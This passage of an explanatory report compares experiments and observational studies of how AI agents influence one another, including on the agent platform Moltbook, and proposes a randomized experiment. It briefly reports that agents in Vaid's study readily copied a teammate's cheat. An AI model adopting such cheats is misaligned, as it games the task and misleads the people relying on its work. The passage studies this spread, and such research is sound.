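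More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that in observed networks, influence generally can't be separated from the tendency of similar individuals to connect.

### Why the experiments and Moltbook disagree

Vaid's agents readily copied a teammate, while Moltbook agents seemed unaffected by the posts they commented on. Much of this difference may come from how long the influence had to last to be detected. Vaid's agents had the cheat in their context as they wrote. On Moltbook, Li, Li and Zhou looked for effects across the next twenty posts, when the original post had probably left the context. Most of the effect in Vaid's study also disappeared when a fresh agent was given only notes. Influence on Moltbook might be strong within a thread but have little effect on later posts.

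How long an adopted habit or opinion could last depends on the agents' memory, and the studies disagree about what memory they have. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have their own memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents that keep no memory between sessions.

Usefulness probably also affects what spreads. A teammate's cheat solved a problem that the agent reading about it had at that moment. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they replied to, so many agents may hardly have been responding to one another.

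An experiment on Moltbook could separate these explanations. In a 2013 study, Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments on a site used by people an initial upvote, which made further upvotes 32% more likely. Randomly assigning votes or replies to agents' posts on Moltbook would show what effect those votes or replies have, even among agents that share a model, a prompt or an owner.
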